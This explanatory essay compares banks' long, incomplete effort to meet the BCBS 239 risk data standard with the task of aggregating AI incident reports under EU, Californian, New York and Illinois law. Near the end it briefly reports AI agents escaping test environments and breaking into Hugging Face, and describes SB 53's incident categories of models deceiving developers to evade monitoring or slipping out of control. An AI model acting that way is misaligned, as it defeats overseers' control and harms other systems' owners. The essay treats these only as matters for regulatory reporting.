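# What bank data reform shows about aggregating AI incident reports across organisations

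## What is risk data aggregation, and what were banks asked to do?

Risk data aggregation, a term from banking, means defining, gathering and processing data about risks so that decision-makers can see an organisation's exposures as a whole. A large bank lends and trades through many departments and subsidiaries, each with its own records, and its managers have to combine those records before they can judge whether the bank is too exposed to one borrower or market. Governments that want to learn from failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem. Developers, the businesses that use their products, public authorities and public databases each hold reports of some failures, and someone has to combine them before deciding which dangers to deal with first.

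Large banks have been working to aggregate their risk data under an international standard, BCBS 239, since 2013. At the last full assessment, only two of 31 banks had fully met it. Work on aggregating AI incident reports is newer and is based on reporting laws and proposals from 2025 and 2026.

### What the financial crisis revealed

A bank's exposure to a counterparty (the party on the other side of a loan or trade) is roughly what the bank would lose if that party failed. The Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of bank supervisors from ten countries, explains in its *Progress Report on Counterparty Data* (2014) that exposure is hard to add up because a bank does business through many legal entities of its own with many outside entities, some of which belong to the same counterparty.

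Suppose a bank has 40 subsidiaries and one of its counterparties has 25 affiliates. The bank must check up to 1,000 pairs of entities, any of which may have loans, derivatives or short-term securities financing outstanding. For each pair, it must find the gross amount, subtract the collateral and hedges that would reduce a loss, and add the remainder to the total.

In the autumn of 2008 many banks could not do this as fast as events required. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) describes an unnamed firm that could total its exposure to a single large counterparty within a day, but at times that autumn needed the figures for a dozen or more. Of the twenty institutions that assessed their own practices for the supervisors in early 2009, two-thirds rated themselves only partly able to estimate such exposures within hours. The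 supervisors thought the self-assessments were too positive overall.

One cause was that banks had grown by merger and kept the systems of the firms they bought. Another was that staff compiled figures by hand. The main exposure model also did not cover some trades, which made up a disproportionate share of the measured exposure. Two years after the crisis peaked, the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010) reported that few firms could total their exposures accurately within one business day and that some needed days or weeks.

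UBS is the best-documented named case, although the exposure it failed to see was to a market and not to a single counterparty. The bank did not know the extent of its exposure to American subprime mortgages until August 2007, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). That exposure was spread across several businesses. One desk in the investment bank had kept about $50 billion of the top-rated slices of securities built from mortgage debt. The unit that managed the group's spare cash held some $30 billion in asset-backed securities, only part of it in mortgages. Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment platform, also held some of the exposure. By mid-2008, UBS had written down about $42.8 billion.

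The Swiss Federal Banking Commission blamed poor data at UBS, but also stress scenarios that were far too optimistic and a general faith in the bank's own controls. A correct total might not have alarmed the people who built up the positions, because they believed that hedged, top-rated securities were safe. In 2007, some of them were considering asking for higher limits.

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, also had trouble with its own totals. Haldane (2012), in *Towards a common financial language*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, recalled that Lehman had mistakenly left a $6 billion commercial property exposure out of its reports to the board. Its firm-wide total also stayed within limits while individual business lines exceeded theirs, so the total hid the breaches. After Lehman failed, the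 firms that had dealt with it could not work out what they stood to lose. The consultancy McKinsey, in a passage that opens Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017), blamed the lack of a standard system for identifying counterparties among their many subsidiaries and affiliates.

### The standard of January 2013

In November 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, called for a common set of expectations on risk data. In response, the Basel Committee, which writes international standards for the public authorities that supervise banks, published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* on 9 January 2013. Bankers call this set of 14 principles BCBS 239, after its number in the Committee's publications. The Committee issued it as a guideline for national supervisors to apply.

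The principles applied first to global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, whose failure could damage the world financial system. Those the Board named in November 2011 or November 2012 had until January 2016 to comply. Banks added later had three years from designation. The Basel Committee also "strongly" suggested that supervisors extend the principles to banks that were important only nationally.

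The 14 principles fall into four groups.

| Group | Principles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and infrastructure | 1–2 | The board's responsibility for risk data, and the systems that carry it |
| Risk data aggregation capabilities | 3–6 | Accuracy, completeness, timeliness and adaptability of the data |
| Risk reporting practices | 7–11 | Accuracy, coverage, clarity, frequency and distribution of the reports that managers read |
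| Supervisory review | 12–14 | How supervisors check banks, force repairs and cooperate across borders |

Under the Basel Committee's definition, a bank aggregates risk data to measure its performance against its risk appetite, the level and type of risk it is willing to take. Because the total is meant to inform decisions, the bank may leave out information only if including it would not have changed what its managers decided.

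### Principles 2 to 7 in plain words

Principle 2, on architecture, says a bank should build data systems that can support aggregation in a crisis as well as in ordinary times. The bank should have integrated "data taxonomies and architecture across the banking group". A taxonomy is an agreed set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them. The bank should also use single identifiers or common naming rules for legal entities, counterparties, customers and accounts. With a single identifier, the imaginary bank above could search all 40 subsidiaries for one code, rather than rely on somebody knowing that two differently named companies have the same owner.

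Principle 3 covers the accuracy of the underlying data. Banks should aggregate data mostly by computer, to reduce errors, and their controls on risk data should be as strong as those on accounting data. The Basel Committee allowed spreadsheets and manual work, but it expected banks to explain why each manual workaround was appropriate and how they proposed to reduce its effect. Banks should also check risk data against its sources, including the accounts where that makes sense. To do all this, a bank first needs a "dictionary" of the concepts it uses, so that every part of the bank defines its data in the same way. If one department counts a loan as in default when it is 30 days overdue and another when it is 90 days overdue, the sum of their defaults has no clear meaning, even if each department counts carefully.

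Under Principle 4 (completeness), a bank should capture data on all material risks across the group, including those off its balance sheet. It should be able to break the data down by business line, legal entity, type of asset, industry and region. It does not have to express every risk in a common unit.

Principle 5, timeliness, sets no fixed deadline. The right speed depends on how quickly a risk can change and how much harm it could do. The Basel Committee lists total credit exposure to a large corporate borrower among the critical risks, for which a bank must be able to produce figures rapidly under stress. Principle 6, adaptability, covers questions that nobody planned for. For example, a supervisor might ask for a bank's credit exposure to a handful of countries on a given date, and the bank should be able to produce it across every business line.

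Principle 7 extends the accuracy requirement to the reports that reach the board. A report can leave something out even when the bank's data is sound, as Lehman's missing $6 billion suggests. Staff should therefore reconcile reports with the data behind them, check for implausible values, and list known errors in an exceptions report. Estimates are acceptable only if the bank has decided in advance how reliable they need to be.

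The Basel Committee wanted banks to meet all of these at once. A bank may trade one off against another only in exceptional circumstances, such as an urgent request about a new area of risk, and its decision-makers should know what they are giving up.

None of the six principles has a numerical pass mark. Banks set their own requirements for accuracy and precision, and supervisors judge whether those are good enough. The Senior Supervisors Group, by contrast, set numerical targets for the counterparty data it collected from large banks. By 2012 it expected each bank to capture at least 95 percent of its exposures to the counterparties it reported, and to deliver the figures within three business days. Supervisors can easily check whether a bank has met a deadline, but they and the bank can disagree for years about whether its data is "materially complete", the Basel wording.

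### Footnote 16

Footnote 16 considerably softens the demand for integrated taxonomies. A bank does not necessarily need a single data model for the whole group, as long as it has "robust automated reconciliation procedures where multiple models are in use". A data model is the plan of a database, setting out what each record describes, which details it holds and how the records relate to one another. The Basel Committee defines reconciliation as comparing items or outcomes and explaining the differences.

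Suppose a bank's risk system sorts loans by borrower, while its accounting system sorts them by the subsidiary that made the loan. The risk system shows €812 million lent to one carmaker. Both systems store the loan number, so a program can match their records without either system changing its categories. It finds only €800 million of the carmaker's loans in the accounts. Of the €12 million difference, €10 million is a loan that the bank signed after the accounts had closed for the day. Somebody still has to investigate the other €2 million.

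This is a considerable relief for a bank with a history of mergers. The Senior Supervisors Group observed in 2010 that merged systems often came with their own taxonomies, and replacing them all takes years. The arrangement depends on a key that both systems share, in this case the loan number. Without one, a program can compare only the systems' totals, which can agree by accident when errors cancel out.

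Footnote 16 is probably the part of BCBS 239 most useful for AI incident reporting, where nobody can impose one database on everyone. Whether it can work there depends largely on whether separate reports of the same event contain details that let a reader match them.

### The same terms applied to AI

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Some definitions also include events that could have caused harm but did not. For example, a hospital's AI system might suggest ten times the correct dose of a drug. If a nurse gives that dose and the patient falls ill, the event is an incident. If a pharmacist corrects the dose before anyone takes the drug, the event is a near miss, which only the wider definitions count as an incident.

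The hospital records the first case in its incident register. An incident register is any collection of incident records, including a company's or an authority's records or a public database. The register's taxonomy might have one category for faulty output and another for misuse by staff, with a rule that a case counts as faulty output whenever staff followed the system's suggestion. It might also grade severity, and under its rules this case is "serious". A reviewer at the company that built the system later changes the grade to "moderate" because the patient recovered within two days. This change is an override, which means that a person or system replaces a classification already assigned under the rules.

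Data lineage is the record of where a figure came from and every change made to it. In this case, it would include the nurse's original report, the first grade, and who changed that grade, when and why. Someone reading a national total of serious incidents could then find out why this case is missing from it.

Reconciliation works much as it does with loans. If the hospital's register lists nine incidents involving the dosing system in March and the developer's lists seven, someone matches the cases and explains the difference. Perhaps one report never reached the developer, and the developer logged two others as a single event.

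The 2013 text of BCBS 239 does not use the words "override" or "lineage", and its nearest equivalents are a rule on expert judgement and a definition of integrity. A bank may use expert judgement in place of complete data only as an exception, and must document it well enough for an independent reviewer to follow. The text defines integrity as freedom from unauthorised alteration, so the reviewer in the hospital example would not breach it by changing the grade if her job allowed her to do so.

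### One banking group, many AI organisations

BCBS 239 governs data inside one banking group. The board approves the framework, senior management funds it, and together they can tell a subsidiary to adopt the group's data dictionary. The Basel Committee said that a group's legal structure should not hinder aggregation, though it made an allowance for laws that stop data from crossing borders. AI incident reporting, by contrast, must combine data from separate organisations that have no common board. The developer in the example cannot order the hospital to rename its categories, and neither has an obvious right to read the other's files.

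Banks also faced the harder problem of combining data across firms. Haldane said that most financial firms had competing in-house "languages" for their data, and that a common language was even less likely between firms than within them. He thought the resulting information failures were also worse between firms, since many banks knew too little about the risks of their counterparties, let alone those of their counterparties' counterparties.

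Supervisors who needed to compare exposures across several banks in 2008 had to organise the data collection themselves, because the banks' internal reports did not show the size and nature of their important exposures. The slides of the Financial Stability Board's *Lessons Learned from the SSG Counterparty Data Collection Exercise* (2012) describe the process. From November 2008, 19 institutions had to submit daily reports, due within two business days, of their 20 largest exposures to each of three kinds of counterparty. A central secretariat ran standard checks on the figures and raised anomalies with each bank. National supervisors later took over the checking, using tests tailored to the firms they knew.

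In April 2011 the supervisors relaxed the timetable to weekly reports within three business days. Thirteen of the 19 institutions were meeting it in 2012, and the Senior Supervisors Group was still most worried about the quality of the data. The banks were reporting sums of money, on a common template, to authorities with direct power over them.

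## How far have banks got, and what held them back?

The Basel Committee asked each country's supervisors to fill in a common template on how far the G-SIBs they oversee had got with BCBS 239, because it does not inspect banks itself. It published the pooled results without revealing any bank's scores. The latest scores, from the Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), cover 31 banks as of June 2022.

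Supervisors gave each bank a mark from 1 to 4 on each principle. A 4 means the bank fully achieves the objective with its existing systems, and a 3 means only minor work remains. A 2 means the bank needs "significant actions" to comply, and a 1 means it has not adopted the principle at all.

More than six years after the first deadline, only two of the 31 banks fully complied with every principle, and there was no principle that all 31 fully complied with.

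### Three rounds of scores

| Assessment | Banks in the sample | Banks fully compliant with every principle | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 29 | 3 | Starting point |
| 2019 | 30 | 0 | Higher than in 2017 on every principle |
| 2022 | 31 | 2 | Mixed; lower than in 2019 on governance, timeliness and accuracy of reports |

The sample sizes come from the 2023 report. The 2019 results first appeared in the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020), which covered 34 banks as they stood at the end of 2018. Small changes in the averages may therefore partly reflect which banks the Committee included.

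The number of fully compliant banks is evidently a poor guide to how the whole group is doing. Between 2017 and 2019, it fell from three to none, even though average scores rose on every principle. Over the next three years, it rose to two while several averages fell.

It is also a severe test, because a single 3 on any of the eleven principles that apply to banks is enough to disqualify a bank. If each bank had an independent 78 percent chance of a 4 on each principle, its chance of getting eleven 4s would be about 6.5 percent (0.78^11), or two banks in 31. Scores are not independent, since a bank with poor systems will struggle with most principles at once, so the true share of 4s was probably lower than 78 percent. Still, most banks had a 3 or a 4 across the principles in 2022.

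Governance scores had spread out since 2019. More banks scored 4, but more also scored 2, and one had dropped to 1. On timeliness and the accuracy of reports, fewer banks scored 4 and more scored 2. The Basel Committee warned that tougher supervision might explain some of these falls, because supervisors in certain countries had begun using more on-site inspections and detailed reviews. The pandemic and other shocks had also exposed weaknesses that supervisors had not known about.

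For example, a supervisor might have given a bank a 3 for timeliness in 2019 because the bank's own documents promised figures within two days, then lowered the score to 2 in 2022 after an inspector visited and found that the figures took five days. The bank may have been just as slow in 2019. If many scores fell for reasons like this, the earlier scores were too generous and the banks did not get worse. Nobody can tell from the published averages how much of the decline happened this way.

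Banks have also been much slower to reach full compliance than they forecast. In the 2019 assessment, 23 of the 34 banks expected to comply fully by the end of 2020, and another six by the end of 2021. By mid-2022, two banks had done so. The Basel Committee also summarised the forecasts as compliance "fully or in large part", and the banks did much better by that looser measure. Many had apparently finished most of the work and then found the rest much harder than they expected.

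### Old systems and manual work

Supervisors regard fragmented and outdated computer systems as the main obstacle. In 2019, nine banks were still materially non-compliant with Principle 2, on data architecture. Many of their systems were "legacy" systems, old ones the banks still depended on. When such systems do not work together, staff struggle to reconcile their data, and the bank then has trouble reporting accurately, reporting quickly and answering unexpected questions.

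Replacing these systems is slow because they depend on one another. If a bank replaces its lending system in one country, it may also have to change the group's risk system, the accounts and the reports to supervisors, all of which take data from the old lending system. A delay in any of these projects can hold up the rest. The Basel Committee found that several banks had not fully assessed how complex and interdependent their projects were.

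Meanwhile, staff fill the gaps by hand. In a review of 25 banks that it launched in 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, found that none fully followed BCBS 239. The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) reports that supervisors found large miscalculations of key risk ratios and limits, and traced them to reconciliation errors, extensive manual adjustments, inconsistent or incomplete data and weak controls. Many monthly risk reports took 40 or more working days to produce. At that speed, managers would not see the figures for the end of January until late March.

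New technology helps little if a bank installs it piecemeal. One unnamed bank in the Basel Committee's 2023 case studies had built many "data lakes", large central stores of data in its original form. Different subsidiaries and departments ran their own, so some data sat unused and some was duplicated. The bank had to list the lakes before it could decide which to close. A committee under the chief executive checked progress every quarter, and the bank eventually removed much of the duplication.

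Several banks also lacked a common taxonomy and complete data lineage, which made it harder to harmonise their systems and find defects. The Basel Committee reported that banks with integrated taxonomies had more accurate and complete data and could aggregate it sooner. One of them had created a group-wide dictionary and held monthly meetings to review known limitations and any adjustments that staff had not made at the source. However, supervisors chose the case studies as illustrations, and a bank that can build a common dictionary may also be better run in other ways, so the dictionary may be only part of the reason for its better data.

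### Money and attention

Many banks had drawn up plans to comply, but the Basel Committee found that the plans were often underfunded and too narrow, and got too little attention from boards and senior managers. The ECB called project management and the role of the management body (roughly, the board and top executives) "root causes" of the insufficient progress.

The ECB attributes the neglect to banks still focusing on the costs and difficulties of better data rather than the benefits. Banks rarely keep systematic records of the losses that bad data causes, so the cost of a new system appears in the budget, but nobody has estimated the losses it would prevent. A manager choosing between a new product and a cleaner customer database can easily put off the database for another year.

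Organisations that record AI incidents may have an even weaker incentive. A bank gets most of the benefit of knowing its own exposures, whereas much of the benefit of a good incident report goes to other companies and to the public, who can avoid the same failure.

It is hard to say whether technology or priorities held banks back more. A board that had taken the problem seriously in 2013 could have paid to replace many old systems by 2022. But the Basel Committee noted that strong governance alone cannot overcome old systems, manual processes and fragmented data. Banks seem to have needed both money and attention, and even then the work would have taken years.

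Some of the delay arose because many banks extended their programmes beyond risk data to financial reports, reports to supervisors and plans for winding up the bank in a crisis. This was often sensible, since the same customer and loan records are used in all of these. Other banks pushed back their completion dates because they had to deal with mergers or new lines of business.

### Banks that called themselves compliant

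Banks tended to rate themselves more highly than their supervisors did, as the Senior Supervisors Group had already found in 2009. Some considered themselves "fully compliant", and in some cases had done so for several assessments, while running multi-year programmes to fix systemic problems with their data.

The Basel Committee explained that most of these banks saw the principles as narrower than the data problems they were trying to fix. Banks have a good deal of room to take this view because they are primarily responsible for defining which of their activities BCBS 239 covers. Suppose a bank decides that the standard applies only to its 30 main risk reports. It documents the data behind them and adds controls, but its customer database still contains thousands of duplicate records, which distort its reports to supervisors and the figures for its smaller subsidiaries. The bank can admit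 that the database needs three years of repairs and still call itself compliant, because it has excluded the database from the standard's scope.

This is not necessarily dishonest. The 2013 text is about risk data and leaves much to judgement, and some countries never wrote the principles into their own rules. But a supervisor can learn little from a bank's declaration about whether its figures are reliable without knowing what the declaration covers.

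Supervisors have since tried to narrow this discretion. The Basel Committee recommended in 2023 that the scope cover all material legal entities and business lines, along with risk, financial and supervisory reporting. The ECB gave similar advice a year later and added the main models banks use to measure risk.

An AI developer could make the same kind of declaration about its incident register. It might truthfully call the register complete while leaving out products still in testing, or incidents that customers reported to a reseller. Anyone relying on the register would need to know what the developer had left out.

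### Letters, reviews and few penalties

When supervisors found weaknesses, they mostly wrote to the bank or required it to commission an independent review. They could also restrict dividends, stop a bank from expanding a business, or impose a capital add-on. An add-on makes a bank fund itself with more of its shareholders' money, which can absorb losses but usually costs the bank more than borrowing. The Basel Committee said supervisors used these stronger measures "only very rarely", despite the lack of progress at several banks. It recommended more forceful measures where serious weaknesses had lasted a long time.

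The ECB has moved in this direction, at least in its threats. It followed the review that began in 2016 with inspections, and in 2019 it wrote to every bank under its direct supervision to demand substantial and timely improvements. In its 2023 reviews of banks, risk data aggregation and reporting received the worst score of any part of internal governance. In 2024 the ECB still judged progress "generally insufficient".

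The 2024 guide explains what the ECB expects of banks under existing law and adds no legal requirements. It covers seven areas, including the board's responsibilities, the scope of the work, data architecture and the speed of reports. The ECB wants one or two members of a bank's top management to be responsible for the data governance framework. It also considers that, in normal times, a bank that needs more than 20 working days to produce a monthly or quarterly risk report will generally be unable to react in time. BCBS 239 gave no such figure. Banks that miss their deadlines for fixing problems risk sanctions and capital add-ons, and in severe cases the ECB may remove the responsible board members.

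These warnings had not produced a measurable improvement by late 2025. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28*, published that November, called progress "slow" and reported that the average score for risk data had not improved since the year before. By then the ECB was applying a strategy, approved in December 2024, that covers every bank it supervises directly. The strategy began with the accountability of boards and is gradually extending to data quality and computer systems. It includes a defined process for escalating cases in which a bank fails to fix problems.

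The ECB does not appear to have published a penalty specifically for poor risk data aggregation, but it has penalised banks for related failings. FF News' *ECB Sanctions J.P. Morgan for Misreporting Capital Requirements* (2026) describes a €12.18 million penalty on J.P. Morgan SE, the American bank's European subsidiary, for under-reporting its risk-weighted assets for up to 21 consecutive quarters. These are a bank's assets, adjusted so that riskier ones count for more, and they determine how much capital it must hold. The ECB found serious negligence, and the bank's own controls had failed to catch the errors promptly, according to GRC Report's *ECB Fines J.P. Morgan €12.18 Million After Years of Capital Misreporting*.

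That penalty was for reporting wrong figures, whereas BCBS 239 concerns a bank's ability to produce accurate data. Wrong figures are probably easier to punish, because a supervisor can recalculate a ratio and show that the bank overstated it. Whether a board pays enough attention to data is a matter of opinion.

The ECB has also used penalties that grow with each day a bank fails to comply with a decision. Finadium's *ECB fines Abanca €187.7k for climate risk compliance breach* reports that the Spanish bank ABANCA paid €187,650 for 65 days, or about €2,900 a day. Crédit Agricole, a far larger French bank, owed €7,551,050 in February 2026, according to Peters & Peters' *Crédit Agricole fined by ECB for climate risk failings* (2026). Both banks had failed to assess their climate and environmental risks properly by a deadline. According to Mondaq's legal commentary on the ABANCA case, the ECB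 set out its expectations, identified the deficiencies, set a timetable for correcting them and imposed the penalty only when the work was still not done. The ECB could take the same steps over risk data.

### The orders against Citigroup

American regulators have acted more forcefully against Citigroup, one of the banks in the Basel Committee's sample. In October 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a consent order against the group's main bank. A consent order is a set of binding demands that a bank accepts, often without admitting the regulator's findings. The OCC found that, for several years, the bank had lacked risk management, internal controls and a data governance programme suited to its size.

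The OCC also fined the bank $400 million, as Nicodemus (2022) reported in the trade publication Compliance Week. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, issued its own order. According to Banking Dive, the OCC's order stemmed partly from an accident that summer, when Citi, using a manual process, mistakenly paid $900 million to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. The OCC told the bank to redesign its data architecture so that more transactions could be processed without manual work.

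Citi was slower to fix its data than some of its other problems. In November 2022, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation accepted that the bank had dealt with certain shortcomings in risk management, compliance and internal controls, but still found weaknesses in its data management. In July 2024, the OCC and the Federal Reserve fined Citi almost $136 million more because it had made too little progress on data quality and risk controls (Bloomberg Law, *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance*, 2025). Jane Fraser, the chief executive, conceded in a statement quoted by Banking Exchange that progress on data quality had not been quick enough.

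The OCC also amended its 2020 order to require Citi to show that it was devoting enough money, people and technology to the repairs. The bank could otherwise have faced limits on its dividends, according to Schroeder's report on the amendment's later removal. The amendment addressed the underfunding that the Basel Committee had complained of across the industry.

In December 2025, the OCC withdrew the amendment, saying the bank's safety no longer required it. Citi (2025) announced that most of its repair programmes were "at or nearly at target-state". But the 2020 orders from the OCC and the Federal Reserve stayed in force. As of October 2026, Citi hoped to submit an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 and then persuade the regulators to lift the orders, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

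A month later, another error became public. Citi's British securities unit had understated its risk-weighted assets by about $35 billion, according to International Business Times' *Citi Forced To Inject Capital After Underestimating Risky Assets By $35 Billion* (2026), which relied on Reuters' unnamed sources. The unit had measured the risk of some trades with an internal model that regulators had not authorised for them. The standard model rated the same trades as much riskier, so Citi had to put more capital into the unit. Citi told Reuters that it had found and fixed the problem that summer and that the unit had met the regulatory minimums throughout.

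The amount was less than 3 percent of the group's risk-weighted assets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *花旗英国证券部门被曝低估风险加权资产约350亿美元* (2026) quoted Wells Fargo analysts, who thought Citi had blundered but nobody should hold banks to a standard of zero errors. The mistake also had at least as much to do with the choice of model as with data quality. But it does show that a bank close to finishing a large repair programme can still send some trades through the wrong calculation.

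Citi's experience is weak evidence that tougher enforcement works. The regulators withdrew the 2024 amendment within 18 months, which suggests that a threat to dividends may get a board to focus on a problem. But by then the data problems had persisted through more than five years of orders and fines, and nobody can know how Citi would have done if regulators had only sent letters.

### Failed reform or moving target?

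The most recent official account is the Basel Committee's newsletter of 6 January 2026, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), which draws on meetings with supervisors and banks. It contains no new scores, so those of 2022 remain the latest full set. Banks still struggled to trace data lineage, produce urgent one-off reports and align subsidiaries in countries with different rules. At some banks, resistance to change, divided responsibilities and a lack of attention from senior managers continued to delay the work. The Committee described meeting the aims of BCBS 239 as "a continuous effort".

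The main defence of the banks' record is that a bank's data has to change as its business changes. A bank that earned a 4 in 2017 and then bought a competitor with different systems might deserve a 2 the next year, even if its original data was as good as before. Supervisors also began to examine banks more closely. Three banks were fully compliant in 2017 and none were in 2019, which the Basel Committee attributed partly to deeper analysis by the banks and to the wider scope of their projects.

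Banks also made progress, with average scores generally higher in 2022 than in 2017. By 2019, they had significantly improved their data dictionaries, and some later cut the number of systems they used or set up central stores of data. One bank in the 2023 case studies had learned to combine its subsidiaries' individual transactions at group level, so it no longer had to rely on totals calculated by each subsidiary.

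But a changing target explains only part of the banks' record. A monthly report that takes 40 working days is too slow by any standard that supervisors have used since 2013. The Basel Committee observed in 2020 that the reasons for failing Principle 2 had "not changed drastically over the years", and in 2023 it repeated its earlier recommendations to banks. A changing target also can't explain why banks underfunded their programmes. Every bank's business is always changing, so the same argument could be used to excuse any bank at any time.

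The reform was slow and incomplete, but "failed" still seems too strong a word for it as a whole. The original three-year deadline was unrealistic for banks that had spent decades accumulating systems. It is harder to say how much the reform achieved, because the scores are supervisors' judgements of what banks can do. The Basel Committee did not publish how often the banks' figures were wrong, how late they arrived or how many needed correction. An authority that collects AI incident reports could record those things from its first year, which would give it a firmer basis than a four-point scale for judging its progress.

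## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how soon?

A company that trains the most capable AI models may have to report a single event to several governments, each with its own definition and deadline. The European Union and California already have mandatory rules, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) have broken out of a test environment.

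Federal officials have relied on advice and political pressure instead. In October 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on a separate reporting process.

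| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Combined results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | No duty to publish |
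| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority | Annual anonymised report from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers above each state's thresholds | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | The state; in New York, an office called DIGIT monitors incidents | New York has announced annual reports |
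| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Organisations training or testing highly capable agents, if they choose | Control incident or near miss | None in law | NIST, NSA and CISA | No duty to publish |
| White House task force | AI developers, under political pressure | Incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | Process still in design in November 2026 | Undecided |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

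Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of high-risk systems to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. The provider is usually the company that developed the system, and the market surveillance authority is the body that polices product safety. The Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose is sensitive, such as choosing between job applicants, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product.

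An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results, which Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) set out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

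Providers have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and 15 to report any other reportable incident. The deadline runs from when the provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first. Article 26 also requires businesses that use high-risk systems to tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident they find.

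Article 73 does not cover every serious failure of a high-risk system. The hospital dosing system described earlier would probably count as a medical device in the EU. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and the manufacturer reports injuries under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Both laws use the term "serious incident", but the 2017 regulation extends it to malfunctions that might have led to serious harm. It could therefore cover both the tenfold dose that the pharmacist corrected and the one that made a patient ill, while a count of Article 73 reports would include neither.

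Article 73 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define and govern high-risk systems until as late as December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Because Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, the delay would in effect postpone the reporting duty too.

The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance on the Article 73 duty. It published a draft for consultation that September.

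### General-purpose models in the European Union

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a different part of the Act. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later.

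Article 55 gives no number of days. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act, accept fixed limits for their first report:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm

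They also agree to update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has said that it includes them, but that guidance is not binding, according to Fischer and Presta. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, although it did so. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

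Companies also tell the public about some failures voluntarily, which governments treat as separate from incident reporting. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defined incident reporting as formal notification to a designated public body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A company can be better at one than the other. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, noted that Anthropic regularly published detailed reports on the misuse of its models, but found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents.

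### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. That is ten times the EU's figure. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
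- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm caused in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon.

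Developers must send most reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California's threshold for reporting is very high. If a thief copied a company's best model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the theft would not fall under the first of the four categories. A company that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the same theft within five days. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout by an AI agent has yet clearly met California's definition, and state officials said the Hugging Face incident did not, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

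California is nevertheless the only jurisdiction in the table with a detailed duty to combine reports and pass on the results. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's attorney general must produce a similar annual summary of reports from employees who raise concerns about their company.

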